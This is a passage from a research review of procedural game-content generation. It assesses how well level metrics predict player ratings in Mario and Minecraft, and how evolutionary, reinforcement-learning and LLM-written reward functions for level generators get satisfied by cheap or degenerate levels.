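| Arc | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 3.46 |
| Random order | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.70 | 3.38 |
| ORE | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.35 | 3.27 |
| Notch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.62 | 3.84 |

In this study, a linearity of 1 means the straightest level. The arc and random-order generators are practically indistinguishable on all four metrics, yet players enjoyed the arc levels more, rating them 2.24 against 2.70 (lower is better). The difference is statistically significant. Mariño and colleagues call it "substantial", which seems too strong given an effect size of 0.21 and ratings that vary by almost two points from player to player. Across all 148 levels, none of the metrics correlated with enjoyment.

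The likely reason is that leniency and density are sums or averages over the whole level, so they barely change when its pieces are shuffled. The arc and random-order generators draw on the same stock of pieces and differ mainly in how they arrange them, so players meet similar pieces in a different order. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), a small experiment, also suggests that arrangement matters. Its 16 participants each played two game episodes generated from their own story idea, one of them built around an emotional arc. The mechanics and difficulty settings were the same in both, and the episodes with the arc tended to get higher marks for enjoyment.

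Leniency was also a poor measure of difficulty. The arc and random-order levels had far lower average leniency than the other two, which should make them much harder, but players reported no significant difference in difficulty between any of the generators. Across individual levels, leniency's correlation with perceived difficulty was only 0.199. (A positive correlation is expected because both scales run from hard to easy.) Mariño and colleagues explain that a level full of enemies may still have an easy path past them.

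The 0.199 probably understates how well leniency can predict difficulty. Before the experiment, Mariño and colleagues had adjusted three of the generators by hand until their levels seemed about as hard as ORE's. That was sensible for comparing enjoyment, but it left less variation in difficulty for any metric to predict. Also, only one player rated each level, so differences in skill between players added noise to the ratings.

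### Counting enemies

A larger set of ratings gave a more favourable result. In *Understanding Mario*, Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017) used 2,715 ratings of 1,437 short levels that the Notch generator had made at many difficulty settings. Each level was 20 tiles wide, about a tenth of a normal Mario level. They computed 89 metrics for each level, 85 of them new, and selected the informative ones with a regression that discards redundant metrics. For comparison, they also had 453 levels that two volunteers had both rated, and 38 that one of the two had rated twice.

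| Quality rated | Best single metric | Its correlation | Two raters | Same rater twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Visual appeal | Presence and position of power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The number of enemies predicted difficulty better than leniency did, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.53, although leniency combines the enemy count with other hazards. Leniency's hand-picked weights made it a worse measure. Its correlation was still more than twice what Mariño and colleagues had found. The two studies defined leniency in nearly the same way but used different levels, and the levels in this study varied widely in difficulty. The correlation between a metric and players' ratings depends on the levels tested as well as on the metric.

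Summerville and colleagues underestimate how well a metric could do, because they treat the agreement between two raters as an approximate upper limit. That makes a correlation of 0.42 with enjoyment look nearly perfect. Suppose each rater reports some shared enjoyment plus independent noise. If their ratings correlate at 0.45, a perfect measure of the shared part would correlate with either rater's ratings at √0.45, or about 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.89 for difficulty. Counting enemies predicts one player's enjoyment about as well as another player's opinion does, but the table shows that neither predicts it very well.

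All the levels came from the Notch generator, whose difficulty setting controls how many enemies it places. The paper therefore says that the enemy count's success "might just indicate" that difficulty in these levels comes mainly from enemies and not from gaps or the arrangement of platforms. Another generator could make levels hard with long jumps and no enemies, and the enemy count would class them as the easiest. For future work, the paper proposes mixing level segments from several generators.

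Their symmetry metric fails in a more instructive way. It divides the level into four quarters. For each quarter q it adds up the horizontal distances of the objects from the vertical midline (X), their vertical distances from the horizontal midline (Y), and their areas (A). The score compares every pair of quarters:

S = Σ (|Xₚ − X_q| + |Yₚ − Y_q| + |Aₚ − A_q|)

An S score of zero means perfect symmetry. Players preferred levels with high scores, with a correlation of 0.19 for visual appeal and 0.27 for enjoyment, although earlier research on screens and images had linked symmetry to visual appeal. In this collection, S mostly measured how much of the grid was full. An empty map scores zero because it has nothing in any quarter, so every difference is zero. Nearly empty levels, which players found ugly, score close to zero for the same reason.

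Two of these researchers had already used symmetry in a generator whose maps people found pleasing. That generator compared only maps with exactly the same objects, so it could not raise its score by removing any. The formula worked under that constraint but was useless as a general measure of beauty.

Players' ratings can also be wrong. Two levels in which a player could hardly die received the top difficulty score of 7 from people who had completed them easily, presumably because they had read the scale backwards. Other disagreements between ratings and predictions are not rating mistakes. The regression predicted the lowest difficulty for one level, but a player who died there rated it 6. Summerville and colleagues suspect that a carnivorous plant came out of its pipe as the player jumped over it. A player who knows the plants will wait for them to withdraw, so the level's difficulty depends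 partly on the player's experience, which a formula that counts tiles does not include.

### Minecraft settlements and their judges

*Minecraft* is an open world made of blocks that players can place and remove. In the Generative Design in Minecraft Competition, entrants submit a program that must build a settlement on unfamiliar terrain. The organisers run each program on three maps and send the results to a jury. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), a report on the first year, describes a panel of game designers, AI researchers, urbanists, architects and people who modify *Minecraft*. They walk through the settlements and score each generator from 0 to 10 on adaptability (how well the settlement fits its terrain), functionality, narrative and aesthetics. A score of 5 means that a naive human could have built the settlement, and 10 means it is superhuman. Judges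 receive guiding questions, such as whether food is easy to get, but are instructed not to use them as a checklist. The competition still relied on judges in 2025, according to IEEE CoG's *GDMC* (2025).

Hervé and Salge tested whether metrics could have predicted the published scores. Of the 18 programs submitted from 2018 to 2020, ten had usable scores and ran in their software. They ran each of the ten in the same 20 places, or fewer for two that kept crashing, and averaged 14 metrics over the results. They adapted some metrics, such as density and linearity, from Mario. Others measured what share of the blocks added by the generator were of a certain kind, such as food, light sources, or "functional" blocks like beds and chests.

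Correlating 14 metrics with four category scores and the overall score gives 70 coefficients. Five had a p-value below 0.01:

| Metric | Judges' score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional blocks | Functionality | 0.85 |
| Functional blocks | Overall | 0.84 |
| Food | Overall | 0.82 |
| Food | Functionality | 0.81 |
| Number of block types | Narrative | 0.81 |

The coefficients are high, but each is based on only ten generators, so a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. Five of the 70 tests gave p-values below 0.01, which is more than chance would usually produce (0.7 on average). However, none of the five would pass a standard correction for 70 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0007; the smallest was 0.002. The five results are also not independent, because functional blocks and food correlate at 0.78 and functionality is a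 quarter of the overall score. They amount to two findings, one about useful blocks and one about variety, and Hervé and Salge call the evidence "relatively weak". *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) reports that the 2021 contest drew 20 entries, so a larger comparison should be possible.

The metrics borrowed from Mario correlated weakly with the overall score, with coefficients of −0.24 for density and −0.19 or 0.15 for linearity, depending on the direction of measurement. This is partly because a settlement occupies only part of its map. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) points out that a measure of disorder, applied to whole maps before and after building, mostly reflected untouched terrain. It adds that players may never see all of a large piece of content, whereas a metric usually covers all of it.

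The same paper summarizes earlier research as finding few correlations between common metrics and players' experience, all of them weak. This accurately describes Mariño and colleagues' results, but the correlation of 0.72 between enemies and difficulty is not weak. In both Mario and *Minecraft*, the best measures were simple counts of things that matter in that game. Someone who knew the game had to choose what to count, and that choice does not carry over to other games.

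Judges also respond to qualities that block counts don't measure. In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023) studied judges' written comments and found that the judges valued usability, a coherent theme and a connection to the real world.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly concern whole games written by language models, and they test automatic evaluators far more elaborate than leniency. *Spec2Game* (2026) compares automatic scores with the ratings that five people gave to 585 generated games. The rank correlation was 0.779 for whether a game did what its specification required, and 0.564 for visual quality, feedback and the choice of actions. Some of that gap arises because the human and automatic scoring used the same rubric for the specification but only partly matching criteria for the rest. Still, the gap fits the older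 pattern in which difficulty is easier to predict than enjoyment or beauty.

*OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for browser games, shows that an automatic judge that inspects source code can rank generators much as people do, even when it often disagrees with them on single requirements. People and the judge checked the same 241 requirements. People considered 75.9% of them satisfied, and the judge only 46.9%. The two agreed in 62% of cases, where about 48% would be expected by chance given how often each approved. Yet they ranked the eight game-writing systems with enough data almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95. Errors on single items largely cancel when averaged over a system's whole output, but this doesn't help an evolutionary search, which keeps or discards one candidate at a time.

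The same distinction applies to *World Craft* (2026), which generates game worlds from text. It reports an average correlation above 0.90 between its metrics and the choices of five players, and concludes that this "robustly" validates the metrics. The comparison covers four models, each apparently contributing one point, and a correlation between four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The *Minecraft* study has this limitation too, since its ten points are ten generators. *Understanding Mario* has faults, but it compares individual levels from one generator, which is much closer to the choice a search has to make.

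Records of play offer far larger samples than questionnaires. Furia and Mocci (2025), in *What Makes a Level Hard in Super Mario Maker 2?*, analysed 26.6 million player-made levels. They measured difficulty by the clear rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which is 25% for the median level. Clear rates don't depend on players reading a rating scale correctly, but they are biased because players choose which levels to attempt. The clear rate of an unpopular level may reflect the skills of the few who tried it. The predictors were mostly facts about a level such as its visual theme, its popularity and how long its maker took to finish it. The study did not test how well layout metrics such as leniency or density predict clear rates.

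### When a generator pushes on the metric

Summerville and colleagues wanted metrics that could serve as fitness functions, and did not intend them to replace player studies. They considered generating levels that maximise enjoyment, and by their figures, the number of enemies is the obvious metric to use for this.

The levels behind the 0.42 correlation contained between 0 and 15 enemies. Both Mario papers cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, the idea that enjoyment is greatest at a moderate level of challenge and falls when a game becomes too hard. If this holds here, the positive correlation means that players saw too few enemies more often than too many. A search that maximises the number of enemies could then repeat the extremal failure of the invented level with a hundred enemies, because a grid of 20 by 15 tiles has room for far more than 15 and the ratings do not cover such levels.

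Increasing a metric can also have the wrong effect within the range. Levels whose enemies were more spread out horizontally tended to be harder (correlation 0.50), but when the regression controlled for the number of enemies, a wider spread went with slightly easier levels. Spread had looked like a cause of difficulty because levels with many enemies usually have them in many places. A generator that relied on this correlation and moved the same enemies further apart would, if anything, make its levels easier.

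In theory, trivial output can maximise the *Minecraft* metrics. Because the functional score is the share of added blocks that are functional, a generator that places only one chest in an empty field gets the highest possible score. One that places a single block of every type gets the highest score for variety. Among the ten real generators, a large variety of blocks may only have been a sign of a careful programmer, like the coins in the earlier example of causal Goodhart. Hervé and Salge warn against optimising these metrics alone, writing that filling a settlement with lights or using every block in the game "is not sufficient, or even a good idea".

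The researchers are more hopeful about Mario, where an automated player can first reject levels that nobody could finish, leaving a metric to choose only among acceptable ones. They do not know what a similar test for settlements would look like. Even in Mario, the automated player would not have rejected a nearly empty, perfectly symmetrical map, because such a map is very easy to finish.

Direct evidence requires players' ratings of content that a search has already optimised, and *Mortar* (2026) provides a little. Its system evolves game mechanics and scores the resulting games by how reliably stronger automated players beat weaker ones. Ten people compared six of these games for interest, novelty, frustration, fun and ease of understanding. Their preferences broadly matched the automatic score but contradicted it in one comparison, which could easily be chance with so few players. Their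 answers also suggested that these small games work best with moderate complexity, and that sophisticated mechanics can overwhelm the basic play.

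## Experiments with hand-written fitness and reward functions

Since 2010, researchers have run many experiments in which a search maximises a formula, usually one they wrote themselves. These experiments show how maximising a formula affects the levels produced, which ratings of existing levels cannot show. Researchers tend to inspect the resulting levels or compute statistics on them, and rarely involve players.

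### Evolving a curve of challenge

Sorenson and Pasquier, in *The Evolution of Fun*, wrote two formulas for how much fun a platform game provides and evolved levels to maximise each. Both start from the challenge of a single jump:

c = d − (F₁ + F₂) + 2M

Here d is the distance between two platforms, M is the farthest the player can jump, and F₁ and F₂ are the platforms' lengths, capped at M. If M is 200 pixels, a jump of 150 pixels between two 64-pixel platforms has a challenge of 150 − 128 + 400 = 422. The same jump between two platforms at least 200 pixels long has a challenge of 150, because the player has more room for error.

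The first formula comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", an intense absorption in a task whose difficulty matches one's skill. With s for the player's skill, fun changes at the rate

df/dt = −(s − c)²

so a level scores best when every jump is exactly as hard as the player can manage. A genetic algorithm evolved 200 levels for 10,000 generations. Each level was a list of platforms, each within jumping range of the one before, so the search could not produce an impossible level. The result kept the challenge nearly constant, as the formula demands, and looked like "a chaotic scattering of platforms".

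This counts as gaming, because Sorenson and Pasquier had said beforehand what they wanted. They took four levels of *Super Mario Bros.* as their standard of fun, and the evolved level scored well without resembling them. They blamed the formula and wrote another, which tracks the player's anxiety, a. Anxiety builds up with each challenge and drains away at a constant rate k:

da/dt = c − k

df/dt = m × da/dt

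The multiplier m is +1 until anxiety passes an upper threshold, then −1 until it drops below a lower one. With thresholds of 20 and 60, a level scores about 40 points while anxiety rises from 20 to 60 and another 40 while it falls back. The level that evolved under this formula alternates hard and easy stretches and looks far more like a designed one. This is only weak support for the formula, because Sorenson and Pasquier had already seen the same sawtooth pattern in the four Mario levels. Anxiety in those levels also peaks shortly before the end, which doesn't happen in the evolved level, probably because the formula gives a cycle the same score anywhere in the level.

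Both runs heavily penalized levels that missed a set length. Sorenson and Pasquier explain that the search would otherwise evolve longer and longer levels to accumulate fun. That is true of the second formula, which adds about 80 points per cycle in the example above. Under the first, fun never rises above zero and every badly matched jump lowers it, so without the penalty, levels with hardly any jumps would score best.

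### Keeping constraints apart from quality

Placing each platform within reach of the last works only if the level is a single line of jumps. *Towards a Generic Framework for Automated Video Game Level Creation* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) presents a more general method, in which the search can produce broken levels and then repair them.

The obvious way to handle broken levels is to subtract a penalty from the score, but a broken level can still win if it is fun enough. Suppose the score is the fun rating minus 10 for each impossible jump. A level with a fun rating of 80 and two impossible jumps scores 60 and beats a playable level with a fun rating of 55. A bigger penalty would reverse this result, but the designer has to guess its size. Throwing away every broken level avoids the guess but also loses levels that are one mutation away from being excellent, and strict constraints may leave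 nothing to breed from.

Sorenson and Pasquier adopted a genetic algorithm that keeps two populations of up to 50 levels each. Levels that break any constraint belong to the infeasible population, where the only aim is to break fewer. Each constraint returns zero if the level satisfies it and a larger number for a worse violation. The passability constraint, for example, counts the places where the player could get stuck. A level whose total reaches zero moves to the feasible population, where a version of the challenge formula scores it for fun. Any of its offspring that break a constraint go to the infeasible population. Because only feasible levels are scored for fun, a high fun score cannot compensate for an impossible jump.

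The method produced Mario levels in 892 and 3,119 generations, each in under half an hour. With new building blocks and constraints but the same fun formula, it also made dungeons in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*, where challenge is measured by the number of monsters near the player's shortest route. In one test the designer fixed a few platforms by hand, and the search added a pit around them because one constraint required every platform to stand above a hole. Sorenson and Pasquier present this as a convenience, but it helps only if the designer wants a pit there.

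Their evidence is a few example levels that nobody outside the project appears to have played. Separating the two populations keeps the search from trading constraints away, but it doesn't make either score a better measure of what the designer wants. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* later kept the two populations and combined them with a search that rewards levels for differing from earlier ones.

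### Rewarding an agent for each edit

An evolutionary search needs a score only for finished candidates, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns faster if it receives a reward for each action. Khalifa and colleagues' 2020 work on PCGRL compared three kinds of agent. The "narrow" agent, described earlier, receives one location at a time. The "turtle" agent moves around the grid and changes tiles along the way, and the "wide" agent can change any tile on the grid.

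Besides the mazes described earlier, the agents made levels for two games. A *Zelda* level needs exactly one player, one key and one door. The route to the key and then to the door must be at least 16 steps long, and there can be no enemies within three tiles of the player. In *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing crates onto targets, a level needs one player and as many targets as crates, all within reach. A solver program must also find a solution of at least 18 moves.

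Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, write the reward for an edit as

rₜ = lₜ₋₁ − lₜ

where lₜ is the level's distance from its goal after step t. If three edits take the distance from 20 to 17, back up to 18 and down to 12, the rewards are 3, −1 and 6. They add up to 8, the total progress made. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by building and demolishing the same wall, because the demolition costs what the building earned. (Training usually discounts later rewards slightly, so the two do not cancel exactly.)

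Rewarding progress does not encourage variety, since an agent with unlimited edits could draw the same memorised maze over every random grid. The cap on edits prevents this. On the ten-by-ten grid in the earlier example, the agent can make only 20 changes, too few to draw a 54-tile maze over a random grid, so it has to build on the existing walls.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the limit on changes after training, the maze agents still changed only 16% to 30% of the tiles on average. If half the tiles in a random grid are walls, drawing a fixed maze over it would change about half the tiles, so these agents were probably responding to the grid they were given. However, the number of changed tiles is only indirect evidence of variety.

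### Why the Sokoban levels were too easy

The *Sokoban* agents mostly missed their goal. With unlimited edits after training, of the 120 levels from each kind of agent, 86.7% were solvable for the narrow agents, 88.3% for the turtle agents and 67.5% for the wide agents. But most of the levels took fewer than 18 moves to solve.

An easy level fails the criterion, so producing one is not gaming in the strict sense, though it could be a milder, related problem. A level with the right pieces, all within reach, and a short solution already earns most of the available reward, so an agent might stop improving there. Khalifa and colleagues instead attribute the easy levels to short training and a weak solver.

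The solver stopped after examining about 5,000 positions. A level that needed a longer search would have looked unsolvable, and the agent would have learned to avoid it. If the puzzles were 5 by 5 tiles, as in a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, a level with one crate would have at most 25 × 24 = 600 arrangements of player and crate, and a solver that never revisits a position could check them all. With two identical crates the maximum is 6,900, so the search could reach the limit. The limit may therefore have discouraged hard levels with several crates, but it can hardly explain why the agents didn't make longer puzzles with one crate.

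The *Zelda* results suggest that the problem lay in training. Measuring a walking route there requires no difficult search, yet the narrow agents had the same trouble. Most of their levels were otherwise good but had routes shorter than 16 steps. All the agents were still improving when training stopped at 100 million steps. The cap on edits, which protects variety, may also have made the levels easier. On a 5-by-5 grid, changing a fifth of the tiles means only five changes, which leaves little room for a player, a crate, a target and a long solution. Even without the cap, the *Sokoban* agents changed only about a quarter of the tiles, as though they had learned to make quick, modest improvements.

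The controllable generators of Earle and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with no such tight cap, and they produced small *Sokoban* levels with a wide range of solution lengths. The two studies differ in too many ways for this result to isolate the cause, but it shows that an agent could reach the goal. Unexpectedly, most of the longer solutions used a single crate and made the player walk back and forth through narrow corridors to get behind it. Solution length includes walking steps, so a designer who uses it to measure difficulty may get levels that require more walking instead of harder puzzles. When the target also specified the number of crates, the generator used several crates to make its levels more complex.

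### Asking for a target instead of a maximum

Earle and colleagues wanted one generator that could produce many kinds of level on request. At the start of each episode, the program draws target values for features such as path length, then rewards the agent for progress towards them. The agent sees only whether each feature should go up, go down or stay the same. This gives a designer control and makes the generator less likely to settle on a single best maze, since different targets require different mazes.

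The agents often reached their targets by the cheapest available means:

| Domain | Feature to control | What the generator did |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Number of separate regions | Filled part of the map with a checkerboard, in which each floor tile is a region of its own |
| *Zelda* | Distance to the nearest enemy, with the longest possible route | Repeated one corridor layout and slid the enemies along it |
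| *SimCity* | Number of residents | Packed housing around one power plant, with no shops or industry and with disconnected bits of road |
| Theme park | Guests' happiness | Put food stalls by the entrance, or nauseating rides there to make guests unhappy |

The clearest case is the checkerboard, which can yield up to 98 regions on a 14-by-14 map, none of which the player can leave. Earle and colleagues describe these results as successful control, and by their stated aim they are. The disconnected roads exploit a rule of the simulation that makes housing next to any road denser. A human player might do the same as a strategy. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whether the designer wanted a high score in *SimCity* or a believable city, which the criterion does not specify.

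In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) suggested that few people had adopted reinforcement learning for level generation, which may be partly because good rewards are hard to design and the generators tend to settle on one solution. They address the second problem by fixing important tiles, such as the player and the door, in random places, varying the shape of the map, and restricting how much of it the agent can see. An agent that sees the whole map can work out its exact position from the borders and redraw a memorised level.

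A comparison of two kinds of agent fits this explanation well. Both trained on 16-by-16 mazes, but one saw the whole map and the other only an 8-by-8 window. Restricting the view lowered the average reward from 51 to 22 on maps of the training size, but raised it from −15 to 59 on 32-by-32 maps, which neither kind had seen. These rewards show that the agent with the restricted view kept satisfying its criterion on larger maps, but not that those maps were good.

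Earle and colleagues extended the work in 2025 by letting several agents edit the same level. This means the program recalculates the reward less often per edit, and the agents again performed better on unfamiliar map shapes.

### Rewards written by a language model

In *PCGRLLM*, a language model writes the reward function instead of the designer. The designer supplies a short story, such as one in which the player must get a key and escape through a door, meeting bats on the way to the key, and the language model turns it into Python code. A random agent then edits one level, and the language model receives the average and spread of the rewards so that it can rescale them if they are too large or too rare. This repeats five times. Next, an agent trains on the function for 50 million steps and generates levels on a 16-by-16 grid. The language model is given the levels, names one problem,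 explains how the reward may have caused it and proposes a fix. The whole cycle runs six times.

A sample function in the paper shows how such code can go wrong. One line gives 5 points when the first monster of a kind appears and subtracts them if the last one disappears, so it rewards change, as PCGRL does. Another line gives 10 points on every step for which the level has no more than three monsters of any kind, a condition that a level without monsters also meets. The agent passes over all 256 tiles three times, so it can earn up to 7,680 points from this line in an episode, compared with 15 for including all three kinds of monster. The two lines do not conflict, so an ideal agent would still add the monsters, but it would have only a very faint signal to learn from.

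To score the results, a pathfinding program traces the player's route and checks which of three monsters (bat, scorpion and spider) come within two tiles of it. Accuracy is the share of the three whose presence or absence matches the story. If the story mentions only bats and the route passes a bat and a scorpion, the level gets two out of three, or 0.67. A route that passes no monsters would also get 0.67 for that story, because it correctly leaves out the scorpion and the spider.

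In one set of experiments, with two stories and OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewards written in a single attempt led to an average accuracy of 0.031. Rescaling raised this to 0.045, feedback on the levels raised it to 0.187, and using both gave only 0.110. Even at the highest of these scores, the levels matched their stories badly. The paper's headline improvement of 415% is the ratio of 0.187 to 0.045, about 4.16, so the actual increase is 316%.

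Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.2 did better on a broader test with four scenarios. The table compares the rewards from a single attempt with those from the full method under three ways of choosing what to revise.

| What the language model revises | Single attempt | Full method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reward function | 0.226 | 0.598 | 0.007 |
| The function with the best accuracy so far | 0.278 | 0.466 | 0.109 |
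| The same, with other high-scoring functions as examples | 0.200 | 0.513 | 0.009 |

The first row is the most convincing because it has the largest gain and the accuracy measure is used only to evaluate the outcome. In the other two rows, the measure is also used to select the function to revise, so it is not an independent check. Results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.28 for the full method. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably write better rewards.

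The evidence that the content of the feedback matters is less clear than the paper suggests. With two stories, specific criticism of the actual levels raised accuracy from 0.033 to 0.156 over six rounds, while general advice left it at about 0.03. In the broader test, when the language model always revised the latest function, specific criticism ended at 0.284 and general advice at 0.365. Specific criticism produced the larger improvement there, but it started much lower.

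The paper compares reward functions written by language models with ones written by people, not with players' opinions. Average accuracy was about 0.42 for both. People did better on the two scenarios that combined several conditions, and the language models did better on the two about spatial layout. The paper suggests having the model draft a reward and a person balance its parts, which seems sensible given where each did well.

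Average accuracy rose from 0.030 to 0.203 when measured accuracy was used to choose which function the language model would revise, but fell from 0.084 to 0.044 when the model's own scores were used instead. The language model could therefore help to rewrite a criterion, but only while a fixed test written by people measured whether the levels were improving.

### Limiting edits to patterns from human levels

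A reward for playability doesn't measure how a level looks, and Bhaumik and colleagues write that levels generated by reinforcement learning can be "downright ugly". In their 2026 *Lode Runner* study, they try to fix this without adding a formula for beauty to the reward. They combine the two generators that did badly on their own, Wave Function Collapse and a PCGRL agent.

The combined program takes its patterns, each 3 by 3 tiles, from one or three human-made levels and builds a new level from an empty grid. At each step it finds the place where the fewest patterns still fit, and the agent picks one of them. The program then removes the patterns that no longer fit elsewhere. If any place has no patterns left, the attempt fails and the agent loses 20 points. A single source level yields 306 patterns, but on average only four or five of them fit beside any given one, so the agent has few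 choices at each step.

The agent earns reward for making more gold reachable and for placing at least four pieces. Without that minimum, a level with one piece of gold next to the player would count as perfectly playable. The program also puts the player at a random position and hides that position from the agent, so the agent cannot learn to place gold next to the player and has to make the whole level well connected.

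Bhaumik and colleagues tested 12 versions, training five agents for each and generating 100 levels per agent. A version that learned from three similar human levels and ignored patterns that occur only once had the highest pass rate, with most of its levels passing. But ignoring rare patterns lowered variety, because the agent had fewer choices and repeated itself. Learning from three very different levels increased variety but led to more failures, since patterns from one level often had no permitted neighbours in another. Each level those agents made kept to one style, such as dense blocks or long ropes, rather than blending them.

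Restricting the agent's edits has an advantage over rewarding a human look. A score for looks would have to be weighted against playability, so the agent could sacrifice one to improve the other, whereas it cannot break the restriction to gain playability. The restriction resembles the cap of 15 enemies in the earlier example of an extremal failure, but it limits arrangements as well as counts. The agent cannot create a 3-by-3 arrangement that no human designer used, though it can still combine familiar arrangements in ways that no designer did.

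Fewer than a quarter of the original levels pass the same test, so a generator that imitated the original designers perfectly would fail most of the time. The combined method brings levels closer to the human-made ones in local appearance, but the reward takes them further away in digging, the game's most distinctive action.

Their survey tested how the levels look. Each of the 18 respondents saw five pairs of pictures and chose the level that was more attractive, looked more playable, had more repetitive patterns or was more like *Lode Runner*. They could also choose both or neither. The levels came from four generators: the two original methods, the version with the highest pass rate and the version with the most variety. The pure PCGRL levels came out ahead only on the question about repetition. Only the version with the highest pass rate beat Wave Function Collapse on looking playable,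 and it did so narrowly, although none of the Wave Function Collapse levels passed the test.

With 90 comparisons spread over four generators, small differences mean little. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that respondents may have accepted levels that were nearly playable, or mistaken hard puzzles for impossible ones. Either way, pictures test the restriction on patterns reasonably well but test the reward poorly. More than half of the respondents had never played the game, though they saw a video of it and several example levels.

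### Turning quality into pass marks

Most of these studies used their own levels, goals and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Khalifa and colleagues published a benchmark in 2025 with 12 shared problems, including mazes, *Sokoban* puzzles, Mario levels, bullet patterns, buildings and the rules of small arcade games. Quality for each problem is defined by a list of conditions with thresholds. For example, a *Sokoban* level must take at least 10 moves to solve, and a small dungeon must force the player to kill 12 enemies on the way out. A candidate passes only with the full score of 1, and a generator's quality is the percentage of its output that passes.

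In the maze problem, a path of 60 tiles earns no more than a path of the required 28, so the reward does not favour extreme mazes as a reward for the longest path would. However, the score also cannot distinguish a barely acceptable level from an excellent one, so any further selection has to come from something else or from chance.

Khalifa and colleagues supply two more measures for this purpose: whether the content matches a designer's request, such as a given number of crates, and whether it differs from the rest of the output. One of their fitness functions combines quality, q, with the match to the request, t:

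- q / 2, if the candidate fails on quality
- (q + t) / 2, if it passes

A level with a quality of 0.9 fails and scores 0.45, even if it matches the request perfectly. A level that passes but matches badly, with t = 0.2, scores 0.6. Every passing level scores at least 0.5 and every failing level scores less, so a good match cannot compensate for a broken level. This single formula does much of what Sorenson and Pasquier did with two populations. A third function rewards candidates for being different, but again only if they already satisfy everything else.

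Three simple methods each ran ten times on every problem with each of the three fitness functions, for a total of 360 runs per method. The table shows how many of those runs had at least one passing candidate in their final set of 100.

| Method | Runs with a passing candidate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, which mixes parents and mutates the result | 224 | 62% |
| Evolution strategy, which only mutates | 191 | 53% |
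| Random generation, keeping the best | 32 | 9% |

The genetic algorithm found a passing candidate more often, but the evolution strategy usually ended with more passing candidates because it kept its best 100 from round to round, while the genetic algorithm kept only ten. Rewarding difference raised variety in some problems and barely helped in others. For *Lode Runner*, Mario and the arcade rules, the genetic algorithm never ended with more than one candidate that the benchmark counted as unique.

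The three methods nearly always failed on large *Lode Runner* levels and failed in every run on the Mario levels. On the arcade rules, however, random generation filled its final set with games that met all seven conditions, including that a player can win, can lose, and does better or worse depending on how it plays. The arcade rules probably account for most of random generation's 32 successes. The games may pass so easily because the problem is easy or because the conditions are undemanding, and someone would have to play them to find out which.

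## Experiments that use automated players and solvers as judges

*Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (Volz, Schrum and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for having a program play each candidate level and scoring what happens. A formula that counts tiles can give a top score to a level that nobody can finish. It also counts things that may never matter in play, such as an enemy that falls into a pit before the player arrives or a hard jump that the player can bypass by an easy route.

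The score then depends on what that program can do. A program with perfect timing may accept levels that no person can finish, while one that lacks some skill may reject levels that people finish easily. The *Lode Runner* test rejected such levels when they required digging, and the *Sokoban* solver may have done the same with puzzles that need a long search.

Strong programs make the second error too. In *Generating Game Levels of Diverse Behaviour Engagement*, Zhang, Bai and Liu (2022) tested three variants of the program that won a 2009 Mario competition. They describe the program as better than people at completing levels, but none of the variants could finish four of the 15 original *Super Mario Bros.* levels they tried. Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, ran the same program on original levels and found that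 it fails partly because it heads greedily for the right-hand edge, while some levels require the player to turn back.

### Counting jumps in Mario

The program uses A*, a planning method that next explores whichever position has the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. Volz and colleagues used the program to judge levels from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one makes levels and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained both networks on 173 overlapping screens cut from a single Mario level. After training, the first network could turn any list of 32 numbers into a screen 28 tiles wide and 14 high. An evolutionary algorithm searched these lists instead of editing tiles, so the candidates kept some resemblance to the original level.

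With p for the fraction of the level that the program completes, the search minimised

- −p, if p < 1
- −p − jumps, if p = 1

Lower scores are better. A level the program abandons at 90% scores −0.9, and one it finishes with 12 jumps scores −13, so a finished level always scores better than an unfinished one. A second function rewarded levels with fewer jumps and added a penalty of 60 to the score of any unfinished level.

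Volz and colleagues ran 40 searches with each function. Some of the best levels from the search for many jumps contained pipes that the network had assembled wrongly, a fault that neither function penalised. One of the best levels from the search for few jumps required only a jump over an enemy and was otherwise trivial. Some searches also found levels that the program could not finish, perhaps because the lists that produce levels needing many jumps are close to those that produce impossible levels.

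Volz and colleagues use the number of jumps as a measure of difficulty, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. The program sometimes gets stuck under an overhang and jumps repeatedly. If it eventually escapes, the first function rewards all of those jumps. They averaged ten attempts per level to reduce the effect of such outliers, but averaging would not help with an overhang that traps the program every time. They present the work as a proof of concept and did not test the levels on human players.

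### Board games scored by self-play

Cameron Browne and Frederic Maire's system Ludi evolved the rules of board games instead of levels. *Evolutionary Tabletop Game Design* (2023) describes its parts: a language for writing rules, a program that can play any game written in that language, a module that measures the rules and the resulting play, and one that evolves new rules. In this language, tic-tac-toe is a small tree of terms that specifies two players, a three-by-three board and a win for three in a row. Crossover swaps branches between games, and mutation alters them. If a mutation changed three in a row to four, self-play would reveal the fault because every game would end in a draw.

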